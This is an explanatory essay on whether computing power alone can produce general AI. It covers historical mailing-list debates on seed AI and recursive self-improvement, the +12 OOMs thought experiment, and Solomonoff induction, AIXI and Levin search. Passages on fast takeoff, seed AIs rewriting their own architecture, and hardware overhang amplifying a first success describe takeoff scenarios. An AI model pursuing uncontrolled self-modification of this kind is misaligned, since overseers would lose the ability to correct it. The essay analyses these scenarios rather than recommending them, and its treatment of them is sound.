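# Whether computing power alone can produce general AI without a workable design

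## What the question asks, and what counts as a design

AI forecasters have long disputed whether computing power alone can produce general AI, meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. One side holds that enough computing power, applied to search, simulated evolution or neural network training, will produce such a system. The other holds that somebody must first have a workable design.

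In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) imagines that every computer on Earth magically becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and data links to match. Researchers have only the methods they would have had anyway up to 2020, but a project that would have used about 10²³ arithmetic operations can now use 10³⁵. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance that somebody in this scenario would build transformative AI by the end of 2020, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He would have said 99 percent if he had set aside other people's doubts. He was arguing against a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, whose best guess amounted to about 50 percent. He estimated that raising the probability from 50 to 80 percent would bring the expected date of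 transformative AI forward by roughly ten years.

In a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considered a similar offer. Around 2011, he would not have been sure what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked ideas. After the paper on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, he knew exactly what he would do with one. The hardware offered is the same in both cases, so the difference is what people knew how to run on it. The fairy example therefore calls for a little care, because she arrives when researchers already have methods that improve with scale. A visit in 1960 might have gone quite differently.

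### The terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, or the hardware that supplies them. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication), and FLOP/s gives the rate. A machine that runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sometimes uses the word more broadly, to include software and infrastructure. The narrow sense is better here because the dispute is about what hardware can do without better software.

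Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The architecture is the plan of units and connections. Training uses examples to adjust the weights repeatedly so that the network performs better. Inference is the use of the trained network to produce outputs. Both use computing power, so "a bigger computer" can mean a larger training run or more computation for each answer.

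Definitions of general AI set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The first standard is lower, because no single adult can do everything that people can do, so a forecaster who adopts it should expect general AI to need less compute. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world rather than its range of abilities, so Kokotajlo's 90 percent does not apply to general AI without further argument.

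Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. One proposed trigger is a seed AI. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term, which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, then use the added intelligence to do so again. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as having enough hardware for many powerful AIs by the time the software exists. The spare machines could enlarge the effect of a first success.

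### Sufficient, necessary, or a substitute

People who say that compute is what matters may be making any of three claims, which some notation helps distinguish. A design is whatever people must specify before the computation starts. For a design D, C(D) is the smallest amount of compute with which D yields general AI, or infinity if no amount is enough.

- Compute is *sufficient* if some design that people already have has a C(D) within reach of real hardware.
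- Compute is *necessary* if every possible design has a C(D) above some high floor.
- Compute is a *substitute* for insight if a design with less insight in it has a larger C(D) that is still finite. The exchange rate is the factor by which C(D) grows when a given insight is missing.

Kokotajlo thinks it is obvious that unlimited computing power would be enough. He cites theorems that neural networks can approximate any function, and the option of searching automatically for the right architecture. He thinks the remaining question is whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. The theorems don't fully support his claim, because they show that a network with suitable weights exists but not that any training procedure would find those weights. Architecture search is better support because searches do find architectures, though someone still has to write the scoring rule that separates good architectures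 from bad ones.

The best-known denial of necessity comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He had no such program, but his claim is hard to refute, because that would mean ruling out every design anyone might think of that needs little computing power. His view is also compatible with sufficiency, since a brilliant program could run on a machine from 1977 even if a crude one would succeed on the fairy's machine.

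McCarthy also gives good evidence that computation can substitute for insight, although he disliked the substitution. Human chess players divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. Chess programs lacked this mechanism and compensated with raw calculation. McCarthy estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, used many millions of times as much computation to compensate, which hardware could supply. The same substitution failed in Go. Go programs were still very bad players in 2007 despite considerable effort, and they reached the top only about a decade later, once programmers had them learn to judge positions. The amount of computation needed to replace an insight in one task is therefore weak evidence about the amount needed in another, and nobody has measured it for general AI.

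Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the tradeoff between intelligence and brute force as a frontier, with one on each axis. Natural selection is at one end because it has no foresight and tries an enormous number of organisms, while human engineers are at the other because they try few candidates and have good reasons for choosing them. He thought it quite possible that some mixture of the two would work, but said he had no strong information about where on the frontier it would be.

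### A ladder of designs

How much do people have to specify in advance? Four levels cover most proposals.

| Rung | What people specify | What the computation must find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enumeration | A routine that lists programs, and a test of success | The whole program |
| 2. Evolution | A population, a mutation rule and an environment | The structure of the mind and its way of learning |
| 3. Training | A network architecture, a learning rule, an objective and data | The weights, and the abilities that depend on them |
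| 4. Explicit design | A theory of the mind's parts and how they fit together | Answers to particular problems |

Enumeration and evolution are both blind search, because they generate and test candidates without a theory of why a candidate should work. Both are also thin designs, as is training, because they specify a general procedure and rely on computation to produce the abilities.

None of these approaches is free of design. Enumeration comes closest, but even it depends heavily on the success test. If the test is a fixed set of exam questions, a program that merely stores the answers will pass. To exclude such programs, the testers need fresh questions and a fair idea of what general ability looks like from the outside. They must also choose a programming language, which determines the order in which programs come up, and a rule for abandoning programs that run too long.

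With evolution, much of the human contribution goes into the environment. One of the projects Kokotajlo imagines for the fairy's computers, "Crystal Nights", is a planet-sized virtual world full of evolving creatures. He cites Cotra's estimate that rerunning evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times more than the budget. His remedies are all design choices. He would start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, make large brains easy to feed, and scatter monoliths that give food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle. It is a guess whether these measures would save a factor of a million, but they show how human ideas can substitute for computation.

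A working system shows the same dependence on a small scale. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes POET, a program that Clune and his colleagues built to invent obstacle courses and train simulated robots to cross them. POET copies a course, alters it slightly, and keeps the new version if it is neither too hard for all the robots nor too easy for any of them. The robots gain skills that nobody planned. But a short list of numbers defines every course (how hilly, how wide the gaps, how tall the stumps), so POET can never produce a door, a pool of water or a game of chess. POET's designers set the limits of what the robots could learn when they wrote that list.

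Two well-known essays from 2019 disagree about how much human insight should be built into systems that learn by training. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, held that seventy years of AI research favour general methods that exploit computation, "and by a large margin". He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the methods Sutton praised are full of human discoveries. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) gives one of his examples, the convolutional network, an architecture for images. It applies the same feature detector at every position in the picture, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat on the left does not have to learn it again on the right. Its designers knew that an object can appear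 anywhere in a picture and built that knowledge into the network. Brooks added that a method which removes the need for one sort of ingenuity requires people to use ingenuity elsewhere. He is right that ingenuity is still needed, but Sutton can also be right that a little of it in the right place achieves much more than a lot of it put into detailed rules. How much human ingenuity today's large networks contain is an important factual question.

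McCarthy worked on explicit design. In logical AI, people write down what the program knows and wants as sentences in a formal language, and the program infers which actions serve its goals. Clune calls the general strategy the manual path, in which researchers first discover all the building blocks of intelligence and then work out how to combine them. He doubts that this path will reach general AI first, partly because there may be hundreds of blocks and they interact. He also counts inventing a better component for a neural network as part of the manual path, even if training produces the rest of the system. That seems fair, since a component such as convolution is a small theory about one part of the problem, and real systems often straddle the top two rungs.

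Some design choice always remains, because *no free lunch* theorems prove that no single learner can achieve high accuracy on every possible problem. A learner that succeeds must have built-in biases that suit the world it is in. Those biases may not need to be elaborate. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real data sets are highly compressible, which means that short programs can reproduce them, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, even untrained GPT models with random weights. A thin design with little more than a bias towards simplicity may therefore work on many real problems.

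Strictly speaking, then, nobody can hold the position "compute with no design". People can disagree about which rung is enough and how much compute it takes there. Clune proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the architecture, the learning rule and the training environments together, and he grants that it is "not free of building blocks". He thinks, with high uncertainty, that it is somewhat more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first. He also concedes that the manual path needs less compute, and says that a sudden abundance of hardware would greatly raise his confidence in his own approach.

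### Two hard cases for the definition

A system that works but that nobody can explain still has a design under the definition above, provided that people specified what went into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes abilities that emerge in training without warning, and that developers struggle to foresee even when they know everything about how they set up the training. These developers know the design completely but still do not understand the result. Much confusion comes from equating having a design with understanding what it produces. A developer's inability to explain a network does not show that it arose from compute alone, and a network's success does not show that its makers had a theory of intelligence.

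Trained networks have abilities that no designer put in or could spell out. This is evidence against McCarthy's 2007 statement that the abilities of computer programs correspond to the mechanisms their designers understand well enough to put in. A defender of McCarthy would cite another of his remarks, that heavy use of computation shows a lack of understanding of how to do the task efficiently. That may be true, but it is a complaint about inefficiency, and a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that understanding has to come first.

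The other hard case is a system whose design a machine found. Kokotajlo mentions antennas that an evolutionary search produced and NASA flew on a spacecraft, where they performed far better than the contractor's version. Clune reports that in 2019 the best architecture on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, also came from an automated search. It would be odd to credit people with designs they never drew, so the definition counts only what people specified before the *outermost* computation began. For the antennas, that computation was the evolutionary search, and people specified the way of describing a shape, the rule for varying it and the simulator that scored it, while the shape itself was output.

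The count of computing power has to follow the same rule. Clune's group trained one network to generate practice images for another, which then learned to read handwritten digits four times faster than it did from real examples. Counting only the second network's training leaves out the computing power used to search for good practice images. In ordinary development, people train a model, test it, change something and train again. Human choices therefore enter between runs as well as before the first one, and the total should include the failed runs.

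Researchers have automated some of these choices more than others. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of systems that learn how to learn, finds that most research automates the learning algorithm, some automates the architecture, and very little automates the environment. Clune made much the same point in 2019. In this line of work, people still mostly decide what a system should practise on.

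A seed AI is the extreme case of the rule. People write only the first program, and every later version counts as output, however little it resembles the original. LessWrong's *Seed AI* allows the first version to have minimal intelligence and places the difficulty in "creating adequate starting conditions". If so, the seed might be short and still be the hardest part to get right, because people have to write it without help and everything after it depends on it.

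## The first debate: write a seed AI or evolve one

Before anyone had a plan for writing a seed AI, several researchers were forecasting general AI from the price of computers. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of this hardware argument in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. They reduced it to two premises:

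- Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of a human brain will become inexpensive within several decades.
- Once such power is inexpensive, somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.

If both premises are true, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

### From cheap hardware to software

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supplied arithmetic for the hardware premise. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina takes 10 × 10⁶ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large,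 which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected a machine of that speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Graphics cards at roughly that price now perform between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations a second, so his price forecast was good, though this does not confirm his estimate for the brain.

Moravec supported the software premise with the record of AI programs. A computer running a million instructions a second could track a white line, and one a hundred times faster could follow a road. Programs that read printed text improved and also began to work differently. At the end of the 1980s, on machines running ten million instructions a second, they used letter-part detectors that programmers had built by hand. Once machines passed a hundred million, new programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec argued that large programs have many adjustable numbers, which a learning procedure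 sets better than an overworked programmer does. On this account, faster hardware makes a less detailed design workable, which is more plausible than the claim that hardware removes the need for a design.

He also expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to process large training sets and copy the results into many cheaper machines. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, a factory computer of that size would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is about thirty times the 10²³ FLOP that Kokotajlo took as his starting point for a large project in 2020, which is close for a guess made in 1998.

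Others who argued from hardware also named a source for the software. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and looked to reverse-engineering of the brain for the software. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, hoped that neuroscience would reveal enough for programmers to imitate the way brains learn. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put theory first in his timetable, expecting a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035 and self-improving AI five to ten years later.

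Critics mostly accepted the premise about hardware but disputed that the software would follow. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, names Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers among them. They objected that someone could own a very fast computer and still not know how to run a mind on it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought software was the biggest bottleneck, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

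Shulman and Sandberg reviewed how much AI had gained from faster machines. By Sandberg's account the link was weak in many fields but real. Hardware had brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, yet better software often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. They suspected that inventions have to come in sequence, since researchers must wait for one experiment before they can design the next. Ten thousand people working for a year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten. (They went on to draw a conclusion about the speed of takeoff.)

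The billionfold comparison is hard to interpret, because nobody has a unit for measuring whether intelligence grew a billionfold. It also doesn't test the software premise, which concerns the years after brain-level computing power becomes cheap. By Moravec's estimate, that power was not yet cheap in 2010. If learning programs work well only above some level of computing power, as his text-reading programs did, we should expect a weak link between computing power and intelligence below that level. The critics were still right that the software premise needs its own support, which a graph of chip prices cannot provide.

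### Breakthroughs or small improvements

Yudkowsky had once argued from hardware trends himself. In 1996 he described human-level machines that design faster machines, so that each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The economist Robin Hanson objected on the Extropians list, a mailing list of futurists, that humanity had tripled in size since 1930 without making hardware double three times as fast (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He added that no one would expect twice as many hardware researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that his serious argument was about software.

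*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described a seed AI by its computing power, its intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning the intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run. A more intelligent program can rewrite its code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. In the simplest case, each gain is *r* times the one before it. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to the first gain divided by 1 − *r*, and the program stalls. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them. Yudkowsky concluded that progress would come in sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, because *r* would have the value needed for slow, steady growth only by coincidence.

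He guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture, because a program that doesn't understand how its parts fit together can speed up what it already does but can't give itself a new ability. He cited Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb but could not program new subject areas for itself. He thought computing power also mattered, and that a crude first seed might need a hundred times the power of a brain, or a tenth of a brain's power, depending on how human programmers compared with the process that wires the brain. But on 18 September 1998, in the exchange among Finney and colleagues, he said that with brain-level computing power and a Manhattan Project he could build an AI of superhuman technological ability within five years.

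In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked what supported this forecast, if not comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. In those cases, people tried the easy big improvements first and soon ran out of them. Most growth then came from many small improvements spread over a whole society. Yudkowsky answered that he saw a different pattern in the history of AI, a few big successes among many failures. He made an exception for fields such as voice recognition, where researchers had the right principles but improved slowly because they had too little computing power.

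Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that is far from true, he concluded, most of the knowledge must lie in small insights that take years to collect. He added that Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that most of the big gains had already been made, and had turned to Cyc, a project to enter vast numbers of small facts by hand.

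Yudkowsky more or less wrote the page. He stated the main idea of general relativity in two sentences, noted that understanding them takes years, and then gave one line each to five big wins in AI. He summarized neural networks as "Catch a pattern in a lot of small, trainable elements". He also said that Cyc had failed all its major goals, so Lenat had succeeded with a big insight and failed with small ones. His reply shows that the test doesn't work, because a short statement of an idea can leave out nearly all the skill needed to use it. It doesn't show that big ideas matter more than small ones, since people presumably spend those years of study learning the small insights Hanson had in mind.

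Two weeks later, in his message of 25 September, *Re: AI big wins*, Hanson put his case more exactly. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As it improves, it tests and carries out each idea faster. But it sensibly starts with the easiest and most promising ideas, so later ones fail more often and take more effort to carry out. Hanson asked why the AI's ability should grow faster than this difficulty.

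Yudkowsky welcomed the argument and accepted it for any single level of intelligence. But he said the outcome depended on whether the AI could reach the next level, where it would think of a new list of ideas. He compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder. A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries is stuck until a human gives a push. Hanson replied that programmers also try their best ideas about architecture first. The next day he added that many familiar kinds of growth produce new lists of ideas without exploding. Yudkowsky had shown that an explosion was possible, but Hanson was right that he had given little reason to expect one.

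The debate had one small experiment to draw on. Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, described a program from Perry's doctoral work in 1984. One copy of the program altered another and tested it on a problem such as finding a short route through many cities. When the altered copy did better, it replaced the first, and the process repeated. The improvement stopped after two or three rounds. Finney suggested dividing the gain in intelligence by the gain in complexity. A program that becomes 10 percent smarter but 20 percent more complicated has a ratio of 0.5, and soon it can no longer understand itself well enough to continue. The result fits both Hanson's list and Yudkowsky's ladder, but it doesn't refute the idea of a seed AI, because Perry had made his seed simple on purpose. He hoped to try again on faster computers.

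### Leitl's case for breeding a seed

Hanson expected AIs to evolve in any case, since some designs would be copied more than others. Yudkowsky wanted evolution only for small components inside the AI. He thought it implausible that anyone would have the power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs before having the power to build one. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but a factor of a thousand is only about ten doublings, which would take ten to fifteen years at the doubling times Moravec reported for the 1980s and 1990s. Running many generations would take more computing power. If people needed several extra decades to work out how to write a seed AI, those trying to evolve one might still succeed first.

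Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, gave a clearer account of what writing a seed AI would involve. Programmers would begin with a single "choreographed" thought, with every step worked out in advance. They would write symbols by hand, such as one for "three billiard balls" with which the AI could recognise three balls and recall a typical set. Later they would delete the symbol for "three" and put the AI in a model world where forming it again would be obvious and useful. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe after several such steps. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided the mind into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He also guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI, and self-improvement only 10 percent. Programmers would therefore still need a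 theory of intelligence, and would have to build most of it into the seed.

Eugene Leitl thought that writing a seed AI would fail. In a passage quoted in *Re: Seed AI milestones* (Atkins, 2002), he argued that every programmer can handle only so much complexity, that teams barely raise this limit, and that general intelligence lies beyond it. In *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Leitl, 2000), he called evolution the only general method known to work. It had already produced compact circuits on reprogrammable chips, though he admitted that this did not yet scale to complex tasks.

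A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, so Leitl proposed first evolving the mutation function, the routine that makes the changes. A population of these routines would alter one another inside a simulated computer, which would discard any that crashed or ran too long. He hoped that after enough rounds the survivors would make changes that usually left a program working, and the search for intelligence could then begin.

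Leitl's message of October 2000, *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, contains the fullest version of his recipe:

1. Choose a starter system that can already process information. Leitl took biology as his guide so that the search would not have to sample a huge number of useless designs.
2. Give it one list of numbers for its senses and another for its movements. These are its only contact with the world.
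3. Between the two, put a network of automata, which are simple units that each store some information and affect the units they connect to. The network can grow, and evolution may produce several kinds of unit.
4. Write a genome that encodes how the units behave, how connections form and disappear, and how the network is wired at the start. The genome can also change the machinery that generates this wiring.
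5. Make the mutation function part of the genome, so that it can adapt which parts to change, when and how often.
6. Run everything on many small processors in a three-dimensional grid, where each exchanges data mainly with its neighbours.
7. Place the creature in a real or simulated world. In *Re: PROJ: Flare*, a message of July 2001, Leitl added that the simulation must be fast and that several creatures should evolve in it together.

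Leitl's recipe requires a lot of design, although the method was meant to avoid it. The genome step shows why he needed it. Moravec put the human genome at a few billion bits and the brain's memory at 100 trillion connections of about a byte each, which is more than a hundred thousand times as much information. Searching for rules that grow a brain therefore means finding far less information than searching for the connections themselves, but somebody has to invent a code in which good rules are easy to find. Leitl called the recipe preliminary and expected to revise it several times.

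The biggest gap is the scoring rule. He wrote that the breeder should repeat the process until it succeeds, but he did not define success or describe the simulated world. A breeder contributes most to an evolutionary search by choosing the scoring rule and the simulated world.

Leitl sketched a cabinet of a thousand signal-processing chips as a better machine for another researcher's attempt to evolve circuits for a small robot. It would hold about a billion one-byte cells and update each perhaps a hundred times a second, for a total of 10¹¹ updates a second. Even at ten instructions per update, that is a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for one brain, and evolution would need a whole population. Leitl knew that a seed would require vastly more computing power.

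### Layers, or bare metal

By February 2002 the argument had moved to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Ben Goertzel already had a project under way to design an AI explicitly. Goertzel (2001) reported in *The Webmind AI Engine* that his company had turned an incomplete mathematical design for a mind into a detailed software design and written much of the code. Its successor, Novamente, would modify itself by rewriting small programs in its own high-level language instead of its underlying C++ code. These programs would run about a hundred times slower than C++ at first, and about ten times slower after planned improvements. Goertzel accepted the slower speed because using the high-level language kept the system's complexity manageable.

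Leitl objected that a seed needs more computing resources in its early stages, so this was the wrong time to waste them. Samantha Atkins defended Goertzel, arguing that good architects get past the limit on complexity by dividing a system into parts so that each part and its interactions are simple enough to understand. She would let people and the AI work in clear high-level concepts, then have automatic tools turn the result into fast code. Dividing a system this way is ordinary good practice in software, and it works when somebody knows where to make the divisions. Nobody knew that for general intelligence, and Atkins granted that success depends heavily on who makes the division.

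Yudkowsky also used the thread to distinguish weak from strong self-improvement. In a weak process, a fixed mechanism improves some content, as when people add to their culture without changing their brains. A strongly self-improving mind changes the mechanism as well. Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, doubted that anyone could make such distinctions mathematically precise. Almost any reasonably rich computing system can imitate any other, so the differences lie in efficiency, and Szegedy pointed out that proving a minimum running time is nearly impossible for most tasks. This difficulty affects the whole dispute, because saying how much extra compute would make up for a missing insight requires the same kind of proof.

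### How developers in fact built capable AI

The leading systems of the 2020s were trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. This learning rule stays fixed while the weights change, so training is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms. Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that people still supply well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data.

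Leitl was right that explicit coding would fall short, and he was right about the machinery. He expected a vast number-crunching project on many closely linked processors with fast memory, and he thought programming languages needed little more than operations on parallel arrays, which is a fair description of how developers train large networks. He was wrong that the method had to be Darwinian. In an evolutionary search, the only way to learn whether a mutation helps is to test it, whereas one gradient calculation gives a useful direction for every weight at once. Developers also used the enormous amount of text that people had already written in place of his simulated world.

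Yudkowsky was right that nobody would breed a thousand whole minds before building one capable system, but hand-coding a symbol for three billiard balls didn't produce one either. The idea that worked was on his own list of big wins, though he gave it only one line. Neural networks also fit the exception he had made for voice recognition, where the principle is right but the computing power is missing. Chalmers's 2010 statement that nobody had come close to the right algorithms also looks wrong, because much of the basic method already existed. It still needed better hardware and many further improvements, and Hanson can fairly claim those improvements for his side. But his forecast in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was at least a century away is now very hard to defend.

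Goertzel's best prediction, in *RE: Seed AI* (2002), was that an AI would learn to prove theorems and write programs by studying human examples, and would pick up strategies that textbooks rarely state. His correspondent replied that nothing would happen if Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work. The correspondent also expected an AI to understand source code well before human language, because it could experiment with code much more easily. Goertzel thought language would come first, since programming takes longer chains of inference. Language models did learn language and programming from human examples, although their developers did not know in advance how this would work. The models wrote fluent prose before they could program well.

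## What a computer without limits could do with no theory of intelligence

The view that computing power is enough is strongest for a computer with no limits on speed or memory. Leitl had to consider how many processors a breeder could afford, but the owner of an unlimited machine could test every possible program instead of breeding them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also assumes unlimited computing power and points out that AI still doesn't become trivial. Perfect chess becomes easy, because the rules define winning and the machine can play out every game, but driving a car doesn't, because even defining the problem precisely is hard. Hutter therefore set out to define the whole problem of AI mathematically, starting from an older theory of prediction.

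### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every program that could have produced it so far:

1. Choose a general-purpose computer (the reference machine) and list all its programs as strings of bits.
2. Give a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the data.
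4. Predict each continuation in proportion to the total weight of the remaining programs that produce it.

Suppose the data are 01010101. A 20-bit program might print 01 forever, while a 30-bit program prints 01 four times and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so the method gives a high probability to 0 as the next bit. The weights have to fall about this fast because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs.

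The method learns quickly without any advance knowledge of the source. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. Each wrong bet eliminates the programs that agreed with it, which held at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below the true program's weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the method makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the equivalent result for probabilities: the method's total extra error compared with any rival program, measured in bits, is less than the length of that rival.

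### From prediction to action

Hutter's AIXI is an agent that uses this kind of prediction to choose actions. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a number r, the reward. Its hypotheses about the world are programs q that take in actions and put out observations and rewards, and each has a weight w(q) of 2 to the power of minus its length. For step k in a life of m steps, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of action in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

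aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) w(q)

The brackets after each symbol show what it ranges over. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a particular history of observations and rewards, including everything AIXI has already seen. The formula multiplies this total by the reward still to come in that history. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible observations and rewards and pick the best action at every later step.

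In a simple example, AIXI has one press left, a choice between a red and a blue button, and only two surviving hypotheses. One is a 10-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for red and nothing for blue. The other is a 12-bit program that gives a reward of 3 for blue and nothing for red. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for red and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for blue, and AIXI presses red. If more presses remained, the calculation would also include the value of what each button's result reveals, so AIXI would explore without a separate instruction to do so.

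Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This result concerns learning from few observations and ignores the number of operations. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, which an eavesdropper can read only by factoring a huge number. The decoding rule is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, even though carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation.

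### Versions that a computer could run

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all, so the sum over programs never finishes. Two procedures based on the same idea of trying everything can run on an ordinary computer.

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, handles problems whose answers a computer can check. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the time, and stops when any program prints an answer that passes the check. For any such problem, if a program of l bits solves it in T steps, the search needs about 2ˡ × T steps. But Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that the search may be extremely slow even when a program of about ten bytes would solve the problem quickly. Ten bytes is 80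 bits, so 2ˡ is about 10²⁴.

AIXItl is Hutter's version for an agent. People set a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per step and a maximum proof length, and the computer does the rest:

1. It generates every string of the chosen proof length and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. From the programs with such proofs, it keeps those no longer than l bits.
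3. At each step, it runs all of them for time t. Each proposes an action and claims a future reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim, receives the next observation and reward, and repeats step 3.

The time per step is of order t × 2ˡ. The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes time of order P² × 2ᴾ for proofs of P bits. Hutter expects this to be much the larger of the two times, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

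If a program within these limits outperforms humans and has the required proof, AIXItl will do at least as well by Hutter's measure, which ranks programs by the rewards they can justify claiming. The proof requirement is a serious restriction, because the guarantee doesn't cover a neural network that acts very well if nobody can prove anything useful about its future reward. Hutter concedes that justifying a good action may take unreasonably long even when finding it is quick.

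### What a large real computer could search

Suppose a project can perform 10²⁷ operations, ten thousand times the starting amount in Kokotajlo's thought experiment, and uses 10⁶ of them to test each candidate program. It can then test 10²¹ candidates. Since 2⁷⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²¹, this covers every program of up to about 70 bits, slightly less than the 72 bits needed to store the word "algorithm" as ordinary text. A thousand times more computing power would add only ten bits to that length, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

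A million operations is also a very short test. Moravec estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, at which rate a million take ten nanoseconds. Running each candidate for an hour at that speed would take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the same amount of computing could test far fewer candidates.

| Total operations | Program length covered, 10⁶ operations per test | Program length covered, one brain-hour per test |
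|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 70 bits | 31 bits |
| 10³⁰ | 80 bits | 41 bits |
| 10³⁵ | 96 bits | 58 bits |

Even a budget of 10³⁵ operations is too small to test every thirteen-byte program. Nobody knows how long the shortest generally intelligent program is, but if it took 1,000 bytes, there would be about 10²⁴⁰⁸ candidates to test. A different programming language could make the program shorter. In a language with a single command for "train a large network on this data", a few bytes might be enough, but then the people who wrote the language would have supplied the design.

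### What people still have to supply

The search needs an automatic check, because a person who spent one second on each of 10²¹ candidates would need about 30 trillion years. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) lists some problems that come with such a check, including proving a theorem with a proof checker and writing code that passes given tests. It adds that most real problems don't come with one, because part of the difficulty is learning what counts as a good answer.

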